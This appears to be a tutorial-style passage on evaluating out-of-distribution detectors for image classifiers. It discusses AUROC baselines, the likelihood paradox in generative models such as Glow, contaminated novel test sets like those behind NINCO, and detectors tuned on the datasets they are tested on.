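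When CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution set and larger compressed files counted as more novel, the AUROC was 0.000 for Omniglot and 1.000 for uniform noise. Counting smaller files as more novel would swap these results. File size therefore separates CIFAR-10 from Omniglot perfectly, although the compressor was never fitted to either dataset and has no information about their classes. An AUROC of 1.000 on this pair is not enough to show that a detector uses anything more than file size does.

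### Measuring the null

Using 50% as the baseline assumes that nothing except novelty separates the two groups. An experimenter can check this by running the test with no novel inputs, which gives a measured baseline.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested detectors on a program that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and a detector scores every step. In the test runs, a fault such as a stuck engine begins at step 166. They also computed the AUROC for runs without any fault, labelling the steps from 166 onwards as anomalous anyway. On these fault-free runs, a detector that responded only to faults would score about 0.5.

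The eight detectors scored between 0.376 and 0.812, and six scored above 0.63. The highest null score, 0.812 (95% confidence interval 0.761 to 0.865), came from a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. That detector's scores differ between the early and late parts of an ordinary landing, so it separates the two periods whether or not anything has gone wrong.

This detector had an AUROC of 0.901 on the runs with faults, which looks excellent against 0.5 but much less so against the null of 0.812. Mittag and colleagues propose an adjusted score, the raw AUROC minus the null plus 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1, which is 0.589 here. They treat it as a diagnostic and prefer to compare each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a fault-free run. That comparison lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.539. Another detector, which checks each step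 against learned models of the spacecraft's motion, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

The matched comparison also changes the chance level of the AUPR. In the original runs, 334 of 500 steps come after the fault begins, so a random detector would get an AUPR of 66.8%. Pairing each faulty step with a fault-free one lowers this to 50%. All these figures come from one game and 20 runs per fault, and the null would have to be measured again for any other system.

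Serrà and colleagues report a similar check for photographs. They trained Glow, a generative model that estimates how probable an image is, on the CIFAR-10 training images, then used those images as the in-distribution group and the CIFAR-10 test images as the "novel" group. The AUROC was 0.564. They describe such values as close to the ideal 0.5, but with tens of thousands of images, the difference from 0.5 is many standard errors. A likely cause is that Glow fits its training images slightly better than other images from the same source.

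The same model scored 0.582 on CIFAR-100, which seems to show some novelty detection when compared with 0.5 but almost none when compared with 0.564. Using test images for the in-distribution group, as Hendrycks and Gimpel do, avoids this problem.

### Below 50%

At an AUROC of 20%, the ROC curve runs mostly below the diagonal. With 10,000 images in each group, a random detector rarely gets an AUROC below 49.2%, so a much lower result means the scores carry information about novelty, but the ranking is inverted.

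Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 20% into 80%. If the builder chose the wrong sign and can see this from the formula, the correction is legitimate. If the builder reverses the sign only because the result on the novel set was poor, the builder has used the labels of that set, which a deployed detector doesn't have. Reversal can also ruin the detector for other inputs. In the file-size example, it raises the AUROC for Omniglot from 0.000 to 1.000 but lowers it for noise from 1.000 to 0.000.

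Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, gives a proof for a simple case. Suppose the in-distribution inputs form a bell-shaped cloud, and the novel inputs form another with the same spread but a different centre. A detector fitted only to the first cloud can measure how far an input lies from that cloud's centre. It has no data on the direction of the novel cloud, so it can't favour that direction. Choosing the larger of A and 1 − A as the AUROC requires labelled examples of both groups.

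Reporting the larger of A and 1 − A also raises the chance level, because the result can't be below 50%. A random detector averages about 50.3% with 10,000 images per group, but about 65% with five per group.

### House numbers more likely than the training photographs

Generative models provide the best-known example of inverted scores. Such a model estimates a probability density p(x) for each image x, and training raises the density of the training images. In 1994, Bishop proposed using low density as a sign of novelty. The novelty score is minus the logarithm of p(x). Researchers usually take the logarithm to base 2 and divide the score by the number of values in the image, which gives bits per dimension, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

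In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. The difference of 1.075 bits, multiplied by the 3,072 values in each image, is about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the model therefore gave a house number a density about 2^3,300 times that of a CIFAR-10 test image.

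The same thing happened with FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. A model trained on it gave its own test images 2.958 bits and MNIST digits 1.833. Nalisnick and colleagues also found the effect in two other kinds of generative model. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow didn't remove it, and stopping the training early would not have either. The effect doesn't occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than its own test images.

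Glow converts an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) with a reversible function, and computes

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |∂f/∂x|

The last term, the volume term, measures how much the function stretches the space around x. It was higher for house numbers and outweighed their slightly lower p(z). Nalisnick and colleagues then built a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, and that version still assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood.

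Their explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, because its pixel values have about the same mean but a smaller variance. For two datasets with equal means, they approximate the difference in average log-likelihood by

½ Tr{H(Σ_novel − Σ_train)}

Here Σ_novel and Σ_train are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and H describes the curvature of the log-density at their common mean. The log-density curves downwards, so a smaller variance gives a higher likelihood. In the constant-volume version of Glow, the difference is a sum of three terms, one per colour channel, and none of them can be negative whatever weights the model has learned. The researchers acknowledge that the approximation is crude, but it correctly predicted that greying the images, which reduces their variance, would raise their likelihood.

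A simplified example shows how strong the effect can be in high dimensions. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a training image comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. The density then depends only on the sum of the squared values, which averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 78. For novel images with a variance of 0.9, the sum averages 2,765 with a standard deviation of about 71. Even though the model's density is exactly right, it is higher for nearly all the novel images than for the training images, so the AUROC is about 0.2%.

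### Image complexity and the later replies

Serrà and colleagues attribute the effect to the complexity of the images. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was between −0.90 and −0.96.

They correct for this by subtracting the file size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's own figure:

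S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.4 bits under the model and 4.5 bits as a compressed file, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.9. The corrected scores are −1.1 and −0.5, so the house number now looks more novel. The compressor acts as a general model of images, and S compares how well the trained model and the general one predict each image.

The AUROCs below are for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The "two-sided" score is the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average for the training images, so unusually high and unusually low likelihoods count equally as signs that an image is novel.

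| Novel inputs | File size | Likelihood | Two-sided | Corrected score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot characters | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.483 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| CelebA faces | 0.414 | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| Traffic signs | 0.356 | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| Uniform noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

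On Omniglot and SVHN, the trained model does barely better than the compressor. The corrected score, S, has no adjustable parameter, but it depends on the choice of compressor. When Serrà and colleagues trained Glow on FashionMNIST and tested it on MNIST digits, S reached 0.997 with one compression format and 0.493 with another. The CIFAR-10 test images scored 0.618 on S even though they aren't novel, so the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 overstates how well S detects novel images.

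Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, distinguish the region where the density is highest from the typical set, which is the region where samples fall. In the simplified example above, the density is highest for an image whose values are all zero, but almost every sample has a sum of squares near 3,072. They therefore test whether the likelihood is typical of the training data, which worked in several of the difficult cases. According to Serrà and colleagues, the method is limited to batches of inputs of the same type, and its reported AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was only 0.420 with batches of two images.

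Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) ask in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* why a model that gives house numbers a high density never generates any. Their answer is that probability is density multiplied by volume, so if simple images occupy an extremely thin region of the space, that region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability. Their detector combines the likelihood with an estimate of the local dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while remaining plausible under the model.

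Some corrections are fragile. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) retested several detectors trained on CIFAR-10 after changing only the brightness of the SVHN images. One method that compares two likelihoods had an AUROC of 0.947 at normal brightness, 0.995 at a fifth of normal and 0.312 at 1.8 times normal. It would seem reliable if tested only on the original images, but it usually ranks the brightened ones as less novel than CIFAR-10 images.

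Diffusion models, a newer kind of model that generates images by removing noise step by step, have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly affects their likelihoods, and proposes another correction. *Resultant* (2024) points out that complexity can't explain failures between datasets of similar complexity, and describes the fundamental reasons as unresolved. Researchers were still working on the problem in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

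### An AUROC of 50% from informative scores

A random detector has an AUROC of 50%, but so can a detector whose scores are informative. Suppose all digits score between 0.4 and 0.6, half of the novel images score below 0.1, and the other half score above 0.9. Each digit then scores higher than exactly half of the novel images, so the AUROC is 50%. Yet flagging every image that scores outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6 would separate the two groups perfectly.

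Unlike the diagonal of a random detector, the ROC curve rises straight to a detection rate of 0.5, runs horizontally across the plot, and rises again at the right-hand edge. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags half of the novel images, so its FPR95 is 50%, compared with 95% for a random detector. With equal numbers of familiar and novel images, its AUPR is about 71%, compared with 50% for a random detector.

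Glow's likelihoods come close to this pattern. They separate both Omniglot and uniform noise from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but in opposite directions, with an AUROC of 0.001 for Omniglot and 1.000 for noise. A novel set drawn half from each would give 0.5005, which could be mistaken for a failure to detect either. The two-sided score reaches 0.999 or more on both, but it isn't a safe replacement in general, because it lowers the AUROC for CelebA faces from 0.621 to 0.458.

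### A trained class labelled as novel

An inverted ranking can also come from a mistake in the test set. Balachandran tested a detector on a collection of scanned documents, with memos as the novel class. The detector switches off parts of a neural network, records how the network's representation of a document changes, and measures how far that change is from the changes recorded for in-distribution documents. Its AUROC averaged 0.326 over five training runs, and no run exceeded 0.41.

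Memos were among the documents used to train the network and fit the detector, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. The test counted this as an error because memos were its novel class. Balachandran removed the memos from the training data, retrained the network and refitted the detector, and the AUROC rose to 0.911. With the original network, the AUROC was 0.936 when the novel class was advertisements, which were not in its training data.

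If we label each trained class novel in turn and compare it with all the others, the AUROCs average exactly 50% when the classes are equal in size, because any pair of examples that raises one class's AUROC lowers another's by the same amount. A class near the centre of the data scores below 50%, and a class near the edge scores above it. Mistaking a familiar class for a novel one can therefore also produce an AUROC above 50% and escape notice.

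Balachandran proposes a test for such mistakes that compares the detectors with a simple classifier given labelled examples of both groups. For the mislabelled memos, this classifier had an AUROC of 1.000, while the best of three detectors reached 0.634. The test raises an alarm if the classifier scores at least 0.95 and the better of two standard detectors scores below 0.65. In 52 trials with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate mistakes and raised one false alarm in 32 correct set-ups. Both misses involved the class "cat", which lies near the edge of the data.

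He then applied the test to 24 standard pairings of a trained network with a novel dataset. It flagged only one, a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, and he attributes this to the similarity of the two datasets rather than to a mistake. The lack of other alarms is unsurprising, because taking the novel images from another dataset keeps them out of the data used to fit the detector.

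The audit covers only four networks, all trained on small images, and Balachandran leaves larger collections such as ImageNet to future work. He set the two cut-offs using the memo case alone, and when he applied the audit's version of the test to that case, it raised an alarm in only two of the five training runs. The test is also designed to detect only one error, which is leaving trained examples in the data used to fit the detector. A novel dataset can contain trained classes without that error. STL-10, one of the datasets in the audit, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The better detector still separated the two datasets with AUROCs of 0.803 and 0.767 on the two CIFAR-10 networks, and the test raised no alarm.

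## When another dataset stands in for a novel class

Hendrycks and Gimpel's AUROC of 96% describes how well one score separates MNIST digits from Omniglot characters. Readers often take such a figure as evidence of something broader, namely that the detector will notice classes missing from its training data. That conclusion rests on three premises:

- The second dataset contains no trained class.
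- The score responds to the new class and not to some other difference between the datasets, such as stroke width, background or resizing.
- Success on one novel dataset carries over to others.

A detector usually looks worse than it is when the second dataset includes classes the model was trained on, and it can look much better than it is when the two datasets differ in image style. Neither error is visible in the ROC curve.

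### Trained classes among the novel images

Besides Omniglot and notMNIST, Kliger and Fleishman tested their MNIST detectors on ICDAR 2003, a collection of Latin letters and digits. They used the digits as in-distribution inputs and the letters as novel ones. They left out nine of the 52 upper- and lower-case letters (o, O, i, I, l, s, S, z and Z) as ambiguous. They describe no such exclusion for Omniglot, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had dropped whole alphabets from it for the same reason.

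Kliger and Fleishman kept the overlapping classes when they tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. They list lion and cat, wolf and dog, and truck and bus, and argue that these overlaps add equally to every method's error. If so, they would lower all the AUROCs without affecting the methods' ranking.

Evidence from larger photographs contradicts this. ImageNet-1K is a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers have assembled many novel test sets for classifiers trained on it. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of twelve such sets and looked for objects from the trained classes. Seven of the results were:

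| Novel test set | Images showing a trained class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the class lists. Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has one for hay. In other cases, the pictures show the same objects even though the labels don't overlap. The "striped" class in Textures includes many zebras, and a photograph of a table knife often also shows a plate.

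These shares limit the scores of even a perfect detector. Such a detector would rank every truly novel image in Places above all the ImageNet images, and would score the other 59.5% like the ImageNet images they resemble. The threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images would also accept 95% of that 59.5%, so FPR95 would be 0.95 × 59.5%, or about 57%. The AUROC would be 0.405 × 1 + 0.595 × 0.5, or about 0.70.

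The overlap can even raise a weaker detector's score. One of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. Oranges are a trained class, but flying foxes are not. A strong network recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as a miss. An older network classified the image as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector rejected it, which counted as a success.

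To measure the effect, they compared the maximum softmax probability with the Mahalanobis score, which is based on the network's last hidden layer. If h(x) is the list of numbers, or features, that this layer computes for image x, μ(c) is the average of those lists over the training images of class c, and Σ is their covariance matrix within the classes, then

score(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ(c))

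The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class centre, with less weight on directions in which the training images vary a lot. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images that contained trained classes from their Species sample, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the softmax score and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. For Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The measured difference between the two detectors had therefore been about seven points too small on the contaminated sets.

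Their remedy is NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image by eye, which is slow and involves many judgements. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet's class is called "orangutan", even though the class's Latin name covers only the Bornean species.

The in-distribution group can contain errors too. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had assigned to none of the 1,000 classes. They confirmed that 655 show something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray". They found a trained class in 962 others and couldn't settle the remaining 980. When a detector correctly flags the barb as novel, the usual test counts a false alarm. The effect on most published AUROCs is small because the 655 images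 are 1.3% of the validation set.

If a detector recognises classes, contamination would lower its AUROC, so a high figure can reasonably be treated as a conservative estimate. This reasoning fails for a detector that responds to image style. Such a detector can flag an Omniglot circle because its line is thinner than that of an MNIST zero, and the test would count this as a success.

### New classes and new image styles

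Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, divide the differences between images into semantic ones, which involve what the classifier is meant to recognise, and non-semantic ones, such as the camera or the image compression. They argue that a detector should flag a new kind of object, but that a trustworthy classifier should still work on images from a new camera. The task determines which differences are semantic. A kitchen with a bed in it is an anomaly for a program that classifies rooms, but a program that recognises furniture should just identify the bed.

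Two datasets usually differ in both ways. To see how much the non-semantic differences give away, Ahmed and Courville fitted a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time. Such a model knows roughly how bright pixels tend to be but can't represent the shape of an object. They used its likelihood as a detection score and reported the average precision, an estimate of the AUPR:

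| Novel inputs | Average precision | Approximate chance level |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% | 50% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.0% | 50% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 58.1% | 50% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 99.8% | 50% |
| iSUN scenes | 99.2% | 50% |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class, mean of ten | 11.2% | 10% |

Liang and colleagues had made the two LSUN sets from the same collection of photographs, one by cutting out small patches and the other by shrinking the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels. Switching between cropping and resizing moved the result from near chance to almost perfect, although the scenes were equally unfamiliar to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

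Cropping also changes what the images show, so this doesn't prove that the resizing software left a detectable trace. Ahmed and Courville found that most of the patches had a uniform colour and texture. Measuring only how much edge detail an image contains gave an average precision of about 87.5% on them. The file-size score in the previous section relies on a similar difference.

A crude score's success on the usual tests doesn't show what a classifier's score responds to. To find out, an experimenter has to keep the image style constant and change only the class.

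### Holding out a class of the same dataset

Kliger and Fleishman trained each method on MNIST ten times, leaving out a different digit each time and treating it as novel. The novel and known digits had been collected and scanned in the same way, so a method couldn't pick out the novel images by stroke width or background. They used training as well as test images of the missing digit, about 7,000 in all, to balance the roughly 9,000 test images of the other nine digits.

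They compared five novelty scores. Entropy, like the maximum softmax probability, measures how undecided the classifier is, but it uses all the class probabilities. The nearest-neighbour scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the closest training images, relative to how far apart those training images lie from their own neighbours. The last score comes from their own method with the added "fake" class. The AUROCs were:

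| Novelty score | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.984 |
| Entropy | 0.964 | 0.947 | 0.984 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.846 | 0.680 | 0.921 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.924 | 0.811 | 0.975 |
| Added "fake" class | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.992 |

All five scores did worst when the missing digit was 4, perhaps because many handwritten 4s resemble 9s. The added class beat the other scores on seven of the ten digits, but its mean was only 0.008 above that of the maximum softmax probability. Kliger and Fleishman give no spread over repeated training runs, so it is uncertain which of these two scores is better.

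The softmax score's mean of 0.963 is close to the 96% that Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained on Omniglot. The experiments used different networks, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the softmax score can detect an unfamiliar character even when the image style doesn't change. This is the best evidence here in favour of the MNIST and Omniglot test.

Photographs are harder. CIFAR-100 comes from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10, so a detector has few differences of style to exploit. Kliger and Fleishman trained on CIFAR-10 and computed a separate AUROC for each of CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories, six of which are shown here:

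| Novel category | Maximum softmax probability | Five nearest neighbours | Added "fake" class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 0.822 | 0.725 | 0.893 |
| Fish | 0.808 | 0.678 | 0.862 |
| People | 0.779 | 0.650 | 0.744 |
| Household devices | 0.778 | 0.781 | 0.768 |
| Carnivores | 0.771 | 0.590 | 0.765 |
| Vehicles 1 | 0.740 | 0.652 | 0.738 |

The softmax score had an average AUROC of 0.789 over all 20 categories. It did worst on "vehicles 1", which includes buses and pickup trucks, and best on trees, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10. The added class had the highest AUROC in 13 categories but did worse than the softmax score on people and household devices. Testing only on trees would make the added class look far superior.

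Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, compared both kinds of novelty on the same networks. They trained on 500 of the ImageNet-1K classes and took novel inputs from random noise, from the Places dataset and from the other 500 ImageNet classes. Before testing, they removed the 18 classes that ImageNet and Places share. ODIN is Liang and colleagues' temperature method, and a one-class SVM draws a boundary around the features of the training images. Each AUROC is an average over five runs:

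| Novelty score | Noise | Places | Held-out ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.976 | 0.823 | 0.785 |
| ODIN | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.852 |
| One-class SVM | 0.985 | 0.828 | 0.696 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.886 | 0.592 | 0.689 |

The one-class SVM and the softmax score perform almost equally on Places, but on held-out classes the SVM falls by 13 points and the softmax score by only four. Testing only against another dataset would therefore have missed a large difference between them. The Mahalanobis score does better on the held-out classes than on Places, so a second dataset isn't always the easier test.

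Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out each class in turn as the default test, because a single split might happen to favour one method. With CIFAR-10, the softmax score's average precision was 34.9%, compared with a chance level of 10%. It ranged from 14.1% when automobiles were the novel class to 49.1% when deer were. The automobile result is close to chance, probably because the model was still trained on trucks.

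Holding out classes also has limitations. Each of the ten classifiers lacks a class, so none is the one an operator would install. The novel images are also as clean as the familiar ones, whereas a real system may see a new object through a dirty lens. These tests show whether a score responds to new classes, but not how it responds when the style of the images changes too.

### Near and far novelty

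Researchers call novel inputs near when they resemble the trained classes in meaning or appearance, and far when they don't. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 photographs are near and house numbers are far. The distinction has no exact boundary, but OpenOOD, a widely used collection of tests, reports results for the two groups separately. In its ImageNet-1K tests, NINCO is near and iNaturalist plants are far.

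Rozumnyi and colleagues give recent results for both kinds and add their own set of 655 images. The network here is EVA02-L, a large image classifier, and each figure belongs to whichever of 21 detectors did best on that set:

| Novel inputs | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| Images from inside ImageNet | 65.0% | 84.2% |

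At the same false-alarm rate, the share of novel images that the detector accepts rises from about one in eighty to almost two in three. The figures are also optimistic, because the best detector varies by set and an operator has to choose a detector before the novel inputs arrive.

The last set is hard because of how its images were selected. They had already passed a human check during the making of ImageNet, so people had mistaken them for trained classes. More than half show a close relative of the class on their label, such as another breed or species. The 65% miss rate therefore doesn't predict the rate for ordinary novel objects. With 655 images, the standard error is about 1.9 points, too small for sampling error to explain the gap to NINCO. The gap may exist both because these images are harder to classify and because they come from the same source as the in-distribution ones.

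ImageNet-OOD raises a different problem because EVA02-L had probably already learned many of the dataset's "novel" classes by name, even though they are missing from the network's list of outputs. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD as a manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes. Those images come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which EVA02-L had trained before its final training on the 1,000 classes.

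Far novelty isn't always easier to detect, either. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) studied object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it. They sorted novel objects into near, far and farther groups. A fox, for example, is near if the trained classes include dogs. The detectors overlooked far objects more often than near ones, but they more often mistook near objects for a trained class.

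The usual AUROC doesn't measure this second kind of failure because it is computed only from the boxes that the object detector draws. With a model trained on road scenes, 59% of the images in one standard novel set had no boxes and so didn't affect the result. Overlooking a camel on the road may be as dangerous for a car as labeling it a horse. Montoya and colleagues also found objects from the training classes in these test sets, including people and dining tables.

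### Rankings that change with the dataset

A detector's AUROC could vary between novel datasets and still be higher than other detectors' on all of them. One novel dataset would then be enough to choose a detector, though not to predict its error rate. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) on 16 pairs of in-distribution and novel datasets, using the same type of network throughout and no tuning on novel images. They left out two pairs because the datasets shared classes.

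No method had the highest AUROC on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12, and ODIN beat the maximum softmax probability on 14. When Tajwar and colleagues trained the networks on a tenth of the images, the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on only three pairs. They attribute its decline to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the amount of training data as well as on the novel dataset.

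They also made two artificial cases with points in a plane. One detector used the softmax probability of a linear classifier, and the other used the distance to the nearest training point. When the novel points lay far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes, the distance detector had an AUROC of 100% and the softmax detector had 0%. When the novel points lay near the boundary, with a few stray training points nearby, the softmax detector had 100% and the distance detector had 32.5%.

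The 0% follows from the shape of the softmax function. Suppose two classes lie on a line at −2 and 2, and the difference between their logits is twice a point's position. A training point at 2 gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%, for its class. A novel point at 10 gets more than 99.9999%, so it looks more familiar than the training data. A novel point at 0.2 gets 60% and looks novel.

A more general explanation uses the probability densities of the two groups, which Kliger and Fleishman also discuss. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best detector for any given false-alarm rate flags the inputs with the largest ratio

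p_novel(x) / p_in(x)

Suppose image A has a density of 2 under the in-distribution group and image B has a density of 1. If the novel inputs are letters, with densities of 6 for A and 1 for B, the ratios of novel to in-distribution density are 3 and 1, so the detector should rank A as more novel. If the novel inputs are photographs, with densities of 1 for A and 2 for B, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, so it should rank B as more novel. No single ranking is best for both, so we can't conclude from a result on one novel dataset that a detector is best in general.

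### Do detectors answer a different question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and argue that better datasets or scores can't solve the problem. A score based on logits measures how uncertain the classifier is between its known classes, while a score based on features measures how far the input's features are from those of the training images. Neither measures whether the input belongs to a new class, and training a classifier only on known classes doesn't encourage it to learn features that would show this.

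In their simplest example, Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of these images correctly, but it didn't need the features that separate cats from dogs to tell cats from vehicles. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

For larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and novel images. This "oracle" uses information that no deployed detector has, so they treat its remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, the error was still above 5% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on images from across the internet. Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten points on average.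 But the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing the right ones requires knowing the novel inputs.

Logit scores also fail on the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several trained classes, because a classifier is rightly uncertain which class to choose. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.

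Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The oracle is linear, so detectors that combine the features in other ways could have a lower error. Li and colleagues report that logit scores do no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that it contains many zebras, which are one of the training classes. In a test with text, the novel sentence pairs came from SNLI, which uses the same three labels as the training data, so a detector may be right to accept them.

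The best reply is that a score can be useful without directly measuring whether an input is novel, as long as it usually changes when a new class appears. The networks in Kliger and Fleishman's experiment had learned only to tell nine digits apart, yet the softmax score detected the tenth with a mean AUROC of 0.963. A network that has to distinguish a thousand classes needs many more features than one that separates cats from vehicles, and Li and colleagues themselves accept that training on many classes generally improves detection. EVA02-L's result on NINCO supports this. It is less convincing to explain that result by saying the model had already learned the novel classes, because more than half of NINCO's classes come from a collection designed to exclude ImageNet-21k.

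Li and colleagues propose instead estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The ratio of densities makes this difficult too, because the estimate requires some assumption about what novel inputs look like. Not knowing what they look like affects every detector, whatever its score measures.

The argument of Li and colleagues therefore rules out a guarantee that a classifier's scores will reveal every new class. The scores may still be useful for detecting particular kinds of novelty, and an operator can measure how well they do so. The risk of missing a new class is greatest when it differs from a trained class only in features that the classifier never needed, as with the dogs and cats.

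### Why the simple pairs are still worth running

Ahmed and Courville criticise the standard dataset pairs but still see some value in them as "very preliminary reliability certification" and for diagnosing odd behaviour. For example, a test on a simple pair showed that some generative models assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. A test with held-out classes alone might have missed this flaw.

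A detector that does well on hard tests can still fail easy ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a set of synthetic images, called unit tests, to check for specific weaknesses, such as failing to detect the output of a broken camera. Many detectors did poorly on them, particularly methods that did well on natural photographs. In Roady and colleagues' experiments, the softmax score of a network trained on half the Places classes had an AUROC of only 0.758 when the novel inputs were random noise.

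Simple pairs also require little computation or manual checking. A small MNIST network trains quickly, and it is clear which images are novel, except for characters that look like digits. If a detector can't separate digits from unfamiliar alphabets, it is useful to learn that before paying experts to check thousands of photographs.

A detector that fails such an easy test should be rejected, even if every other detector passes. The tests are less useful for ranking detectors, and a common objection to them is that so many methods score close to 100% that they no longer distinguish good methods from better ones. A developer should require a minimum result on each dataset separately, because an average can hide a failure. A detector with an AUROC of 1.00 on nine datasets and 0.60 on a tenth still averages 0.96.

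## Detectors tuned on the dataset they are tested on

The MNIST and Omniglot experiment uses no Omniglot images before the test. But researchers tune many well-known detectors on some images from the novel dataset and test them on the rest. The AUROC then measures how well the detector separates in-distribution images from those of a dataset it was tuned on, which may be much easier than detecting novel images from elsewhere.

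### How novel images enter a detector

The lightest use of novel images is to choose a setting. ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, has two settings: the temperature that divides the logits, and a perturbation size ε. Before ODIN scores an image x, it moves every pixel value up or down by ε, in whichever direction raises the maximum softmax probability S(x):

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x))

The gradient ∇ shows how log S changes with each pixel. The perturbation usually raises S more for in-distribution images than for novel ones, so the scores of the two groups move further apart.

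Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each novel dataset and tried ten temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes on them. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 and tested it on the remaining images. They repeated the search for every novel dataset, so each one has its own perturbation size, as *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, the best size was 0.0018 for resized LSUN scenes and 0.0038 for cropped ones. An operator has to choose a single value, and *Generalized ODIN* proposes a way to do so without novel images.

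Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit several numbers instead of choosing two. They compute a Mahalanobis score M(l) at several layers l of the network, not only the last, and add the scores up with weights α(l):

score(x) = Σ α(l) M(l)(x)

Logistic regression, a standard method for two-class problems, finds the weights that best separate in-distribution from novel images. It uses a validation set of 1,000 images for each pair of datasets, so each novel dataset again gets its own detector.

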